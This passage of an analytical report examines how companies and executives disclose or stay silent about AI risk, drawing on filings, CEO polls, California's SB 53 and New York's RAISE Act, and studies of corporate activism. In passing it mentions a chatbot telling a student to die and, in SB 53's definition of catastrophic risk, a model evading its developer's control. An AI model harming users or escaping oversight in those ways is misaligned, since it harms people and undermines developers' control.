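Companies look more forthcoming in their annual filings. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Its later update, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, put the share at 83 per cent by December 2025. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, examined more than 30,000 filings from American companies of all sizes and found that the share reporting AI risks rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent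 for 2024.

These shares are probably higher than MIT's because they include dangers to the company's own profits. For example, a retailer that tells investors it may fall behind rivals in adopting AI has disclosed an AI risk without acknowledging that AI might harm anyone else. Legal and competitive risks were the most common in the filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied. They also closely read what 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms, wrote about AI, and found nothing about it displacing workers or acquiring dangerous capabilities.

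American law encourages this emphasis. Companies must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to other people belongs in a filing only if it could cost the company money. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested the effect by matching 1,901 incidents in which AI did harm with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to democracy or the news media.

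In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already told investors about the kind of harm the chatbot did, but it did not mention the kind the news outlets suffered, either before or after it happened.

British companies also mention AI risk more often than they explain it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found that 41.2 per cent of listed companies' annual reports mentioned AI as a risk in 2025, up from 2.8 per cent in 2020. Only 4.3 per cent described how the harm might come about and what the company was doing about it, and 8.5 per cent mentioned effects on the workforce. The paper's example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". Including or omitting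 a sentence like that is no evidence of whether a chief executive worries about AI.

### What executives have told pollsters about extinction

The best-known poll of chief executives on extinction dates from June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polled company heads at an online event he hosted. According to Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, 34 per cent of the 119 respondents said AI could destroy humanity in ten years, and another 8 per cent said five. The remaining 58 per cent said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

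The result is weaker than it sounds. Forty-two per cent of 119 is about 50 people, and they had all chosen to attend an event partly about AI. None of the answers Egan lists would fit someone who thought a catastrophe was possible in 30 years' time. People who think AI could destroy humanity may also think this is very unlikely.

Egan reports that on another question at the event, 58 per cent said the potential catastrophe of AI was not overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 per cent said this and also said that AI could never destroy humanity, perhaps because they had a smaller catastrophe in mind. But the exact wording of the question is uncertain, because Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* describes it as whether AI could have catastrophic implications, with 42 per cent saying yes and 58 per cent no.

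The executives who spoke at the event were mostly cheerful. Chief Executive reports that one company head after another gave examples of how AI was already helping, and Doug McMillon of Walmart said it often felt as if they were "only limited by our imaginations". Nobody outside the poll knows how McMillon answered it, and the speakers may all have been among the unworried. Still, about 50 company heads gave an answer in the poll that very few have given in public.

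The Yale poll is more than three years old, and AI has become far more capable since. There seems to be no later published poll of chief executives on the same question. The nearest substitute is Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears*, an undated survey of 114 chief information officers, the executives who run companies' technology. In that survey, 67 per cent agreed with the extinction statement of May 2023, but 72 per cent described their own concern about AI as an existential threat as slight or moderate, and 19 per cent had none. Executives may therefore endorse a warning that someone shows them without worrying much about it themselves.

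Recent surveys of executives are mostly about business. *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 60 per cent of 142 chief executives named AI or new technology as a top risk to their industry. A chief executive might give that answer because they fear a cheaper competitor. The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that 41 per cent of executives were concerned about a lack of control or understanding of AI decisions. That concern could be about losing control of AI, but it could just as easily be about a bank that can't explain why its software refused a loan.

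### Why one poll found 99 per cent and another 9

Executives have answered far more questions about jobs than about extinction, and their answers about jobs seem to conflict. The consulting firm Mercer surveyed senior executives around the world in September and October 2025 for Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), and 99 per cent expected AI to lead to at least some job losses within two years (Madhyamam, *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years*). A few months later, KPMG (2026) asked 100 heads of large American companies how AI would affect their workforce over the next year. Fifty-five per cent expected to hire more people because of AI, 36 per cent expected no net change, and only 9 per cent planned to cut jobs because of it (Axios, *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*, 2026).

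KPMG's three answers add up to 100 per cent, so the firm seems to have asked about the overall effect, while Mercer asked about any reduction. A bank that expects AI to replace 200 call centre staff and plans to hire 300 AI engineers could truthfully belong to both Mercer's 99 per cent and KPMG's 55 per cent.

Two other surveys help show how much the question matters. In KPMG's summer 2025 survey of chief executives worldwide, 35 per cent were planning cuts in some areas over the next two to five years because of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) covers a survey of 750 American finance chiefs, 44 per cent of whom planned some AI-related job cuts, according to Fortune (2026).

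| Who answered | Period | What they expected or planned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads of large US companies | 2026 | Fewer workers because of AI | 9% |
| Chief executives worldwide | Two to five years from summer 2025 | Cuts in some areas because of AI | 35% |
| 750 US finance chiefs | 2026 | Some AI-related job cuts | 44% |
| 825 senior executives worldwide | Two years from autumn 2025 | At least some cuts because of AI | 99% |

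Mercer's result and KPMG's differ by 90 percentage points. Roughly 35 of those points could come from asking about "some" cuts instead of a smaller workforce, judging by the answers of the finance chiefs, who were also American and also describing 2026. Mercer's longer period probably explains part of the rest, and its sample might too, since it covered many countries and included executives other than company heads. Nobody has asked the same executives both questions, so the gap can't be divided exactly, but the two results conflict much less than they appear to.

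Mercer's 99 per cent figure is also compatible with very small job losses. Fortune reports that the finance chiefs' plans amounted to cutting about 502,000 jobs across the American economy, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces while smaller ones expected modest gains.

A better measure of worry about mass unemployment comes from Just Capital, which asked corporate leaders whether they expected large-scale job losses within two to three years. The share who did rose from 13 per cent in spring 2026 to 22 per cent in the summer, but each survey covered only about 100 leaders, so the rise could be due to chance. Even 13 per cent is well above the 3 per cent of the largest companies that acknowledged inequality and unemployment in the MIT study, although that study covered different companies. The difference between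 what executives say privately and what companies publish is clearest on jobs.

### Disbelief, inattention or withholding

Some executives are silent because they don't believe the danger is real, a view an informed person can reach. Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) reports that, in the week of the Yale poll, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the field's most honoured researchers, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Most of the executives in the Yale poll also said extinction could never happen. In autumn 2025, 93 per cent of corporate leaders expected AI to be good for society overall within five years, according to TechRadar's *Corporate leaders and investors enthusiastic about AI*. But that is weaker evidence of disbelief, because someone can expect great benefits and still fear a one-in-ten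 chance of disaster, as Amodei does.

Other executives may hardly have thought about AI risk. This explanation fits companies that only buy AI. In the MIT study, the largest companies in farming, mining, construction and general manufacturing acknowledged an average of 0.6 AI risks each, while those in software, telecommunications and media acknowledged 7.1. Chief executives also face more immediate dangers. Ninety-one per cent of those in KPMG's survey were concerned about AI-assisted malware. An executive who is busy with malware and spends no time on misalignment may tell a pollster that extinction is a serious risk, then give it little more thought.

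Inattention probably doesn't explain silence among the companies that build general-purpose AI. Alphabet, for example, has employed researchers on misalignment for years. Only two of the 13 such companies in the study acknowledge misalignment in their corporate documents. The others may not believe it is a problem, or they may be worried but not saying so, perhaps for legal reasons. They may also have discussed it in model cards, which the researchers left out. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

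Executives are most plausibly withholding what they expect AI to do to jobs. An executive who tells Mercer in confidence that AI will replace some staff has reason not to tell the staff, who might leave early or organise against the plan. The evidence that executives are hiding great alarm about extinction is much weaker. Quartz reported that most executives in Just Capital's first survey called safety and security a top priority, yet most planned to spend a smaller share of their AI budgets on it than investors and the public wanted. Executives who secretly expected a catastrophe would probably spend more, unless they thought their company's spending couldn't help prevent it.

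Most silent executives outside the AI industry are probably at most mildly concerned and have given the subject little thought. This judgement is tentative because the only direct poll of chief executives dates from 2023, before most of them had used AI at work.

### A survey that could settle it

None of these polls links an executive's private answer to what the same person has said in public. A researcher could do so by interviewing several hundred chief executives in confidence and then searching their speeches, press interviews and letters to shareholders. The researcher would ask how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how much time they had spent thinking about it, whether they had ever decided against speaking about it, and how many other chief executives they thought were worried. Comparing that last estimate with the executives' own answers would reveal any pluralistic ignorance.

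Executives who don't believe AI is dangerous are likely to give low estimates of the risk, explain them, and give much the same answer six months later. Those who have never thought about it would often say they don't know, and their estimates are likely to change a great deal after a short briefing. Executives who are withholding their views are likely to give high, steady estimates in private without having said anything similar in public.

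An experiment inside the survey could measure more directly how many executives keep their worry private. The researcher would tell a random half of the executives that their answers would appear under their names, and promise the others anonymity. If 40 per cent of the anonymous group expressed serious worry and only 10 per cent of the named group did, about 30 per cent of executives would be keeping that worry to themselves.

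Some executives may not trust a promise of anonymity. Social scientists address this problem with a list experiment. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus "I am seriously worried that AI could cause a global catastrophe". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals whether they agree with the sensitive one. If the average is 1.9 for the short list and 2.2 for the long one, about 30 per cent agree with the extra statement.

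However, the method needs a large sample. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, a poll the size of Yale's would have a margin of error of 36 percentage points. Reducing the margin to ten points would take more than 1,500 executives, and few pollsters can reach that many.

An easier test would be to compare what chief executives say about AI in the two years before they leave their jobs and the two years after, when they have less to lose by speaking. If many begin to warn about AI only after leaving, as Hinton did when he left Google, that would suggest executives commonly withhold their worries while in the job. If they stay silent, most of them probably had few worries to withhold.

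### What California and New York make developers publish

Two state laws limit frontier developers' freedom to stay silent about AI risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment, including what part outside evaluators played.

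SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's control. The definition therefore leaves out mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it lets them remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

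Developers must report critical safety incidents to a California state agency within 15 days, but Saeri and colleagues note that those reports are not public. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will similarly require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

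These laws could help show whether developers were withholding information. If a company that had published little about loss of control produced a detailed assessment as soon as the law required one, it probably knew a good deal already. But neither law requires chief executives to disclose their personal fears, and a framework written to satisfy a regulator is weak evidence of them.

Neither law covers companies that only buy AI. A bank that uses a frontier model to answer its customers does not have to publish a framework, and a retailer does not have to tell anyone how many jobs it expects AI to replace. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a short common list of AI risks, with additions for their industry and their role in building or using AI. Evidence from other subjects suggests that compulsory reporting can change what companies do. When Britain made listed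 companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a comparable result from American mining, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

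## What studies find when a company takes a stand, declares neutrality or says nothing

No law requires the head of a bank or retailer to talk about AI risk, so the decision depends partly on how staff, customers and investors would react. Researchers have measured reactions to company statements about elections, guns, racial justice, climate policy and voting law. None of the studies below concerns AI, and nearly all are American. They are a guide to how people would react to statements about AI risk only if that subject resembles the ones studied.

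### Workers who disagree with their employer

Burbano (2021), in *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance*, tested in a field experiment whether an employer's politics affect how hard people work. According to Columbia Business School, where she teaches, about 780 freelancers on the site Upwork did a task for one company and answered questions about their political views. A second company then hired the same people. It told some of them, chosen at random, that it supported gender-neutral bathrooms, others that it opposed them, and the rest nothing.

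Workers were given text to translate and could choose to translate extra. Those who disagreed with the company's position translated an average of 103 optional words, compared with 272 for those who heard nothing about it, according to Ivy Exec, a careers site. The quality of their work was also lower. Workers who agreed with the company did no more and no better than those who had heard nothing. Burbano's explanation is that people are surprised to learn that an employer disagrees with them, but not that it shares their beliefs.

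The online appendix to *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. In December 2017, 863 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned $1 for looking up ten pieces of data and could choose to look up 30 more. Workers who had heard nothing about the employer's politics did 10.5 of the optional items on average. Those who disagreed with its view of President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement did 6.8, about 35 per cent fewer. Those who agreed did 9.9, too close to 10.5 to count as a difference. This experiment is weaker evidence because workers gave their own views on climate policy only after hearing the employer's.

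Freelancers doing a small job for an unfamiliar company risk little by putting in less effort, whereas salaried staff could harm their careers. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets*, which covers large companies, found that chief executives' statements had no statistically significant effect on employees' productivity or retention. Burbano's experiments are therefore stronger evidence that disagreement can demotivate people than of how large the effect would be in an ordinary company.

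### An election and the storming of the Capitol

Burbano compared taking a stand only with silence. *When (not) to talk politics in business* (Bondi, Burbano and Dell'Acqua, 2025) also tested declared neutrality. In its first study, 1,153 Americans read about four imaginary companies shortly before the November 2020 presidential election. Each was a technology company in California, an oil company in Alaska or a food company in Pennsylvania. A separate test had confirmed that people expected the technology company to lean Democratic, the oil company to lean Republican and the food company to lean neither way. Participants rated their agreement with "I have a positive opinion of this company" on a 7-point scale, learned what the company's chief executive had told customers, and then rated their agreement again.

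One chief executive urged people to vote for Joe Biden and another for Donald Trump, both in strong terms. The pro-Trump email said that "anything less than a vote for Trump is a vote against America". A third chief executive said the company would take no political position because it should focus on its mission. In the silent condition, participants learned only that the chief executive had sent an email.

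Compared with silence, taking a side lowered opinion of the company by 0.77 points on average, and declaring neutrality raised it by 0.44. Endorsing Biden lowered opinion by 0.30 points, and endorsing Trump lowered it by 1.23. In both cases opponents reacted more strongly than supporters. When a company endorsed Biden, Democrats' opinion of it rose by 1.03 points and Republicans' fell by 1.86. Independents disliked both endorsements.

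Declared neutrality raised opinion most among Republicans, by 0.82 points, and made almost no difference among Democrats. Bondi and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps companies that people expect to be partisan, and that a company nobody associates with politics may as well say nothing. Their evidence for this is thin, because chance could explain the effects they found for all three companies. Declared neutrality raised opinion of the technology company by 0.27 points and the oil company by 0.12, and lowered opinion of the food company by 0.14. They have firmer evidence that taking sides does more harm to a company with no expected leaning. An endorsement lowered opinion of the food company, which had none, by about half a point more than it did for the other two.

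The second study took place in January 2021, after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. This time the chief executive did one of four things: denounce the members of Congress who had voted against certifying the election result, decline to denounce them, declare neutrality or say nothing. Of the 1,754 participants, 74 per cent were confident that the election had been fair. Compared with silence, denouncing the members raised opinion of the company by 0.39 points, declining to denounce them lowered it by 0.76, and declaring neutrality made no difference on average.

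That average combines opposite reactions. Declared neutrality lowered opinion of the company by 0.29 points among people who trusted the election and raised it by 0.81 points among those who distrusted the election. When most people agree on an issue, the majority may take a company's neutrality as sympathy for the other side.

Some of the companies in the second study also suspended political donations to the members they denounced, which should have shown that they would give something up for their position. The paper concludes that mentioning donations strengthened people's reactions. But a table in its appendix shows that opinion of the denouncing companies was 0.37 points lower when they suspended donations than when they only made a statement. The denunciations were popular, so a stronger reaction should have raised opinion. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether giving something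 up makes a company's position more believable.

### How many people have to agree

Suppose a share p of the audience agrees with a statement and thinks better of the company by G, while everyone else disagrees and thinks worse of it by L. The average change in opinion is

pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when

p > L / (L + G)

If a company gains as much from each person who agrees with its stand as it loses from each person who disagrees, more than half the audience must agree for the stand to produce a net gain. If it loses twice as much from each person who disagrees, more than two-thirds must agree.

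A company that endorsed Biden gained 1.03 points among Democrats and lost 1.86 among Republicans. To break even, it would have needed an audience that was 64 per cent Democrats (1.86 ÷ (1.03 + 1.86)), or nearly two for every Republican. A company that denounced the members of Congress gained 0.88 points among participants on its side and lost 1.03 among the rest, so it needed only 54 per cent on its side to break even, and it had 74 per cent. Weighting the gain by 74 per cent and the loss by 26 per cent gives an expected average gain of 0.38 points, close to the 0.39 that Bondi and colleagues measured.

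The researchers also recalculated their results for audiences with different mixes of opinion. With five Democrats for every Republican, endorsing Biden raised the average opinion of the company by 0.55 points. With five Republicans for every Democrat, endorsing Trump still lowered it by 0.27, because Republicans' opinion rose so little that 94 per cent of the audience would have had to agree with the endorsement to offset the loss among Democrats. When the researchers gave equal weight to people who trusted and distrusted the election, the benefit of denouncing the members of Congress disappeared. These calculations reuse the same people's answers, so they do not show that other issues would produce similar gains and losses.

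People's purchases may differ from what they tell researchers. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) used transactions from a payment card network to study 116 prominent cases in which companies took a position on a controversial social issue. The network carried about 20 per cent of American consumer spending, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, which published the study. When a quarter of consumers had heard of a company's stance, those who agreed with it spent about 19 per cent more with the company in the following month, and those who opposed it spent about 12 per cent less. The company's revenue rose by about 3 per cent. The effects on both groups faded but were still detectable a year later.

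| What the company did | What changed | Among those who agreed | Among those who disagreed | Share who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed Trump | Opinion, in points | +0.14 | −2.30 | 94% |
| Declined to denounce members of Congress | Opinion, in points | +0.30 | −1.13 | 79% |
| Endorsed Biden | Opinion, in points | +1.03 | −1.86 | 64% |
| Denounced members of Congress | Opinion, in points | +0.88 | −1.03 | 54% |
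| Took a well-publicised social stance | Card spending | +19% | −12% | 39% |

For spending, the relevant share is of a company's existing sales, because a regular customer counts for more than an occasional one. The 39 per cent figure means a stance can pay even if most of those sales go to people who dislike it.

Several things could explain why outspoken companies did better on customers' spending than on opinion ratings. Giving a company a lower rating takes no effort, but an angry customer has to find another shop. The experimenters also assigned positions at random and worded the endorsements harshly, whereas real companies tend to take positions that their customers and employees share. For a retailer, the spending figures are the better guide. But companies that foresaw a bad reaction probably kept quiet and so are missing from the data, which means a typical silent company should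 not expect to gain 3 per cent by speaking.

In Burbano's experiments, workers who agreed with the company's stand did no measurable extra work. G is therefore about zero for staff, and under the rule 100 per cent of them must agree. The same statement could attract customers while making some employees less willing to work.

The rule also leaves out people who take neither side. Independents made up 29 per cent of the first study's audience, and their opinion of a company that endorsed Biden fell by 0.41 points. With that many Independents, the endorsement would have left the audience's average opinion of the company unchanged only if about 50 per cent were Democrats and 21 per cent Republicans.

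### When people notice silence

*When corporate silence is costly* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers Blackout Tuesday, a day when a company's silence was conspicuous. On 2 June 2020, shortly after police killed George Floyd, supporters of the Black Lives Matter movement filled Instagram with black squares. The study followed 312 large companies that sell clothing, jewellery and sports goods in the United States. Of these, 124 joined in, and 178 said nothing on Instagram, Twitter or their own websites.

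Because the event took place on Instagram but not on Twitter, the researchers could compare each silent company's results on the two platforms:

effect of silence = (Instagram after − Instagram before) − (Twitter after − Twitter before)

Subtracting the change on Twitter removes the effect of anything that affected the company equally on both platforms, such as a sale or a lockdown. Qin and colleagues estimate that over the next four weeks, silence slowed the companies' growth in Instagram followers by 33 per cent and reduced the likes on their posts by 12 per cent. Companies suffered more if their closest competitors had joined in, because that made their own silence easier to notice and harder to excuse. Companies with a narrow market niche suffered less, probably because fewer people were watching them and those people gave them the benefit of the doubt.

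The study compares silence on a platform where the issue was prominent with silence on one where it was less prominent, so it does not show that the silent companies would have done better by posting a black square. Bondi and colleagues cite earlier research, partly by the same team, in which brands that supported Black Lives Matter also lost consumer support on average. A company may lose some support whatever it does on a sufficiently heated issue. Followers and likes are also an uncertain guide to sales.

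Silence attracts more criticism when people expected the company to speak. Christopher Bruno and Tyler Wry of the Wharton School analysed more than 18,000 critical social media posts about large American companies during a 2021 dispute over a Georgia law that critics said restricted voting. Knowledge at Wharton describes two kinds of expectation. People may predict that a company will speak because it has done so before, or they may think it ought to speak because it has power over the issue or is close to it. Among silent companies, a moderate rise in the expectation that a company would speak was associated with about 5 per cent more criticism, and a rise in the expectation that it ought to speak with 19 per cent more. When both rose together, criticism was about 43 per cent higher, much more than the two separate effects combined.

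Companies that gave in to mounting criticism and spoke late often made things worse. The early critics, mainly on the left, thought the late statements were too little. The statements also set off attacks from the right, because people who had been content with the silence resented the company for taking any stance. Companies drew less criticism if they spoke early or backed their words with action, as UPS did by promising money to nonpartisan groups that help people register to vote.

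This research is still under peer review, and it can't fully separate cause from effect, since the companies that waited may have been the ones with the most to fear. But its findings are consistent with a conclusion in the Journal of Management Studies that chief executives' activism is more credible when they have a visible record of social responsibility. A chief executive who first mentions AI risk the day after an AI disaster will have no such record.

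### Companies that profess values

*Taking a Stand* (Korschun, Rafieian and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the way a company describes itself affects how customers react when it speaks or abstains. The researchers approached people about to enter a branch of a pharmacy chain. Some read that values guided the company, and others that it adapted to what the market required. Each person then read a short article reporting that the company had supported a proposed gun control law, opposed it or abstained from comment. After shopping, participants told the researchers whether they had bought anything they hadn't planned to.

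Overall, about 18 per cent of customers made an unplanned purchase, whether or not the company took a stand. But the effect of taking a stand depended on how the company described itself, Korschun explained in the magazine GOOD. When it professed values, 24 per cent of customers made an unplanned purchase if it took a stand and 9 per cent if it abstained. When it professed results, the figures were 13 per cent and 26 per cent. These effects held after the researchers allowed for each customer's own view of the issue.

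Further experiments linked the result to hypocrisy. When a company that claimed to have core values would not give its opinion, people suspected it was hiding something. Korschun and colleagues found that this suspicion was stronger if the company had been free to speak. Silence is usually harder to notice outside an experiment. Few customers read about a shop's failure to comment just before they walk in, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary silence.

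Many companies now publish principles for the responsible use of AI. If the head of such a company refuses to discuss what could go wrong with AI, customers may react as they did to the pharmacy that professed values. The same refusal would be less inconsistent coming from a discount grocer that has only promised low prices.

### Neutral people and neutral companies

Studies of individuals have found less favorable reactions to neutrality. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026), published by the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes 11 studies led by Gabrielle Adams and two colleagues. In one, 600 people read about a colleague who supported an increase in immigration, opposed it or claimed to be neutral. They rated the neutral colleague's morality as poorly as that of a colleague who disagreed with them. In another, 605 people imagined a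 holiday dinner at which a guest took a side or stayed neutral on a proposed site for supervised drug injection. They saw the neutral guest as more strategic, more anxious to avoid conflict and more apathetic than one who took a side.

Bondi and colleagues found a different pattern for companies. Republicans thought 0.82 points better of a company that declared neutrality and 1.86 points worse of one that endorsed Biden. If declared neutrality offended everyone as much as open disagreement does, it would be a bad choice for a company, because it would not gain the approval that taking a stand earns from those who agree.

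People may expect different things of a dinner guest and an oil company. A guest who claims to have no view on a neighbourhood dispute seems to be dodging the question, but a company can plausibly say that politics isn't its job. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed invented academic profiles to 3,700 Americans, who found politically neutral scientists the most credible. This offers some support for the explanation, because impartiality is part of a scientist's job.

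None of these studies tested a sincere "I don't know". A leader who admits to being unsure about AI risk reveals something about their beliefs, unlike one who refuses to take a position. Listeners might still confuse the two, especially if they already suspect the company of avoiding the subject.

### What shareholders do

Investors react less than customers to most statements. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets* found that in the three days around a chief executive's statement on a social issue, the company's shares gained an average of 0.12 per cent relative to the market, which is small compared with a share price's ordinary daily movement. Store visits rose 3 per cent in the month afterwards. Visits rose 19.7 per cent in the most Democratic counties and fell 3.9 per cent in the most Republican ones, where they had almost recovered within eight weeks. Quarterly sales rose for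 about half a year, but the researchers found no effect on long-term profitability.

These figures apply mainly to liberal statements, because 97 per cent of the statements in the sample leaned towards the Democrats and none towards the Republicans. Share gains were larger the first time a chief executive spoke on an issue. When a chief executive was responding to a recent event, gains were also larger if no rival in the industry had spoken first.

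Investors seem to object more when a statement damages a company's relations with the government. In *To Advocate or Not to Advocate*, Bedendo and Siming (2021) studied the business leaders who resigned from President Trump's two advisory councils in 2017 over immigration, climate policy and his response to a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville. Shareholders reacted negatively to the resignations and welcomed decisions to stay. Bedendo and Siming think investors feared the companies would lose political influence. They found no significant shareholder reaction to a letter in which 30 chief executives urged Trump to keep the United States in the Paris climate agreement.

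Investors might react just as little to a joint letter on AI risk. That would reassure a nervous chief executive, but it would also make the signature weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use was more like the resignations, because it put the company's relations with the government at risk.

Other research on share prices is mixed. Bondi and colleagues cite two studies in which shares fell on average after companies took a stand, and one in which investors rewarded companies that took more extreme positions on gay rights. Together, these results give a chief executive little reason to expect a statement to make shareholders much richer or poorer, unless it provokes someone with power over the company.

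### Whether AI risk divides people

The Strategic Management Society quotes Bondi as limiting the advice against taking sides to issues that are "close to 50-50". Whether AI risk is one of them depends on what a leader says about it. A leader who says that AI could do serious harm and that companies should test it carefully probably has broad support, since safety has been the public's top concern about AI in Just Capital's surveys. That situation resembles the one in the Capitol study, where joining the majority helped. Calling for slower AI development is more like endorsing a candidate in an election, especially now that the Trump administration has attacked people who call for it.

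AI also differs from the subjects of both studies because so many people are in the middle. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 39 per cent said AI does more harm than good, 9 per cent said it does more good than harm, and 52 per cent said it does equal amounts of both. Suppose a chief executive said that AI does more harm than good, and people on each side reacted as strongly as the two sides did to the denunciation of members of Congress. If the people in the middle didn't react, average opinion of the company would rise by 0.25 points. If they disliked the statement as much as Independents disliked the Biden endorsement, it would rise by only 0.04 points. If they reacted as Independents did to the Trump endorsement, it would fall by 0.41 points.

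The reactions in this example come from topics other than AI, so the totals are only illustrative. But they show that a leader deciding whether to speak about AI needs to know how undecided people would react, which is harder to learn from a poll than how many people are worried.

Acknowledging AI risk gives opponents less to object to than warning about it does. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd may still accept a chief executive's remark that experts disagree and that the company is following the debate. Such a remark would probably bring only a small gain and a small loss, so it is worth making if the gain is larger. But critics may treat even a mild remark as taking sides, as people have learned to do with climate change.

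### Whether AI risk is part of the business

When Amodei says that AI could escape human control, he is describing a possible defect in his company's product, as the head of a carmaker would be if he talked about faulty brakes. This is not CEO activism, because AI is his company's core business. Most of the findings on elections and civil rights therefore apply only loosely to frontier developers.

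The boundary between political and business issues is not always clear. Bedendo and Siming counted the heads of Uber and Tesla as activists for leaving Trump's councils, even though Uber relied on immigrant drivers and Tesla made electric cars. Their results held when they excluded both companies, which is slight evidence that investors care more about a statement's political consequences than about how closely its subject relates to the business.

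The research on expectations applies more directly to developers. Their silence is more noticeable because they have power over the danger, several of them have spoken about it before, and their rivals keep speaking about it. When the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, they made it harder for any other developer to avoid the subject. Declared neutrality would also be a strange choice for a developer, because it can't claim, as a food company can about an election, that whether people will be able to control its models has nothing to do with its mission.

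For a retailer or a bank, the findings on corporate activism apply better when the subject is human extinction. Customers don't expect a grocer to have a view on extinction, other grocers are silent too, and a strong statement would be a surprise. On this evidence, a grocer risks little by saying nothing until asked. This doesn't apply to its own plans for using AI, because they are part of its business.

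## What employees want to hear from their leaders about AI

When a bank replaces part of its call centre with chatbots, its staff may want to know whether they will still have jobs next year. They may also want to know how the software could fail, for example by giving customers bad advice. Some may want the chief executive to say publicly where AI is taking society. An employee can want one of these without the others, so a clerk worried about redundancy may not care about the chief executive's views on human extinction.

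The evidence that people want candour from their leaders is strongest on jobs. Outside the AI industry, there is little evidence on whether they want candour about the risks of the software, and the evidence on whether they want leaders to advocate publicly is mixed.

### Candour about jobs

In January 2026 Just Capital asked 1,000 American adults which actions were critical for companies that adopt AI. A majority, apparently about two-thirds, chose giving staff advance notice of AI-driven changes and being open about them, according to its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). Eighty per cent of corporate leaders said their companies offered AI training, but no more than 39 per cent of companies provided any one of the other forms of support on the list, including advance notice.

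Just Capital attributes the gap to how few companies have laid off many people because of AI. Only 9 per cent of the leaders reported significant job cuts so far. This is a fair reason not to offer redundancy counselling yet, but a weaker reason not to have told staff what to expect, because notice has to come before the cuts.

American law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which is not long to retrain. The law doesn't apply to a company that stops hiring, and 55 per cent of the corporate leaders thought the most likely result of AI was fewer entry-level jobs. Much of the change they expect would therefore involve no layoff notice.

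The survey covered the general public, not employees specifically. It also left out the 28 per cent of people who neither used AI nor wanted to learn about it, and some of them may be the workers who dislike AI most.

Many people doubt that leaders will be open about jobs. In November 2025 the communications firm Edelman published a poll that asked people in five countries to choose whether business leaders were more likely to be fully honest with employees about job cuts from generative AI or not. According to Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), 70 per cent of Americans expected leaders not to be fully honest, as did 69 per cent of people in Britain, 62 per cent in Germany, 56 per cent in Brazil and 39 per cent in China. In *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom*, the firm's head, Edelman (2025), gave the share as two-thirds or more in the developed countries, which slightly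 overstates the German result.

"Fully honest" is a high standard, and the poll offered no middle answer, so someone who expected a little evasion had to give the same answer as someone who expected outright lies. The question was also about business leaders in general, and people tend to think better of their own employer's leaders. In Edelman's main survey of nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries, 66 per cent of employees trusted their own chief executive to do what is right, while 54 per cent of the public trusted chief executives in general.

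Junior staff, at least, trust their own chief executive less on AI. In the five-country poll, 47 per cent of employees in the lowest job grades trusted their chief executive to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 68 per cent of those in middle grades and 77 per cent of executives. Executives, who are the most likely to approve an announcement about AI, are therefore also the most likely to believe it. Junior staff put more trust in scientists and AI researchers, at 60 per cent, and in "someone like me", at 69 per cent.

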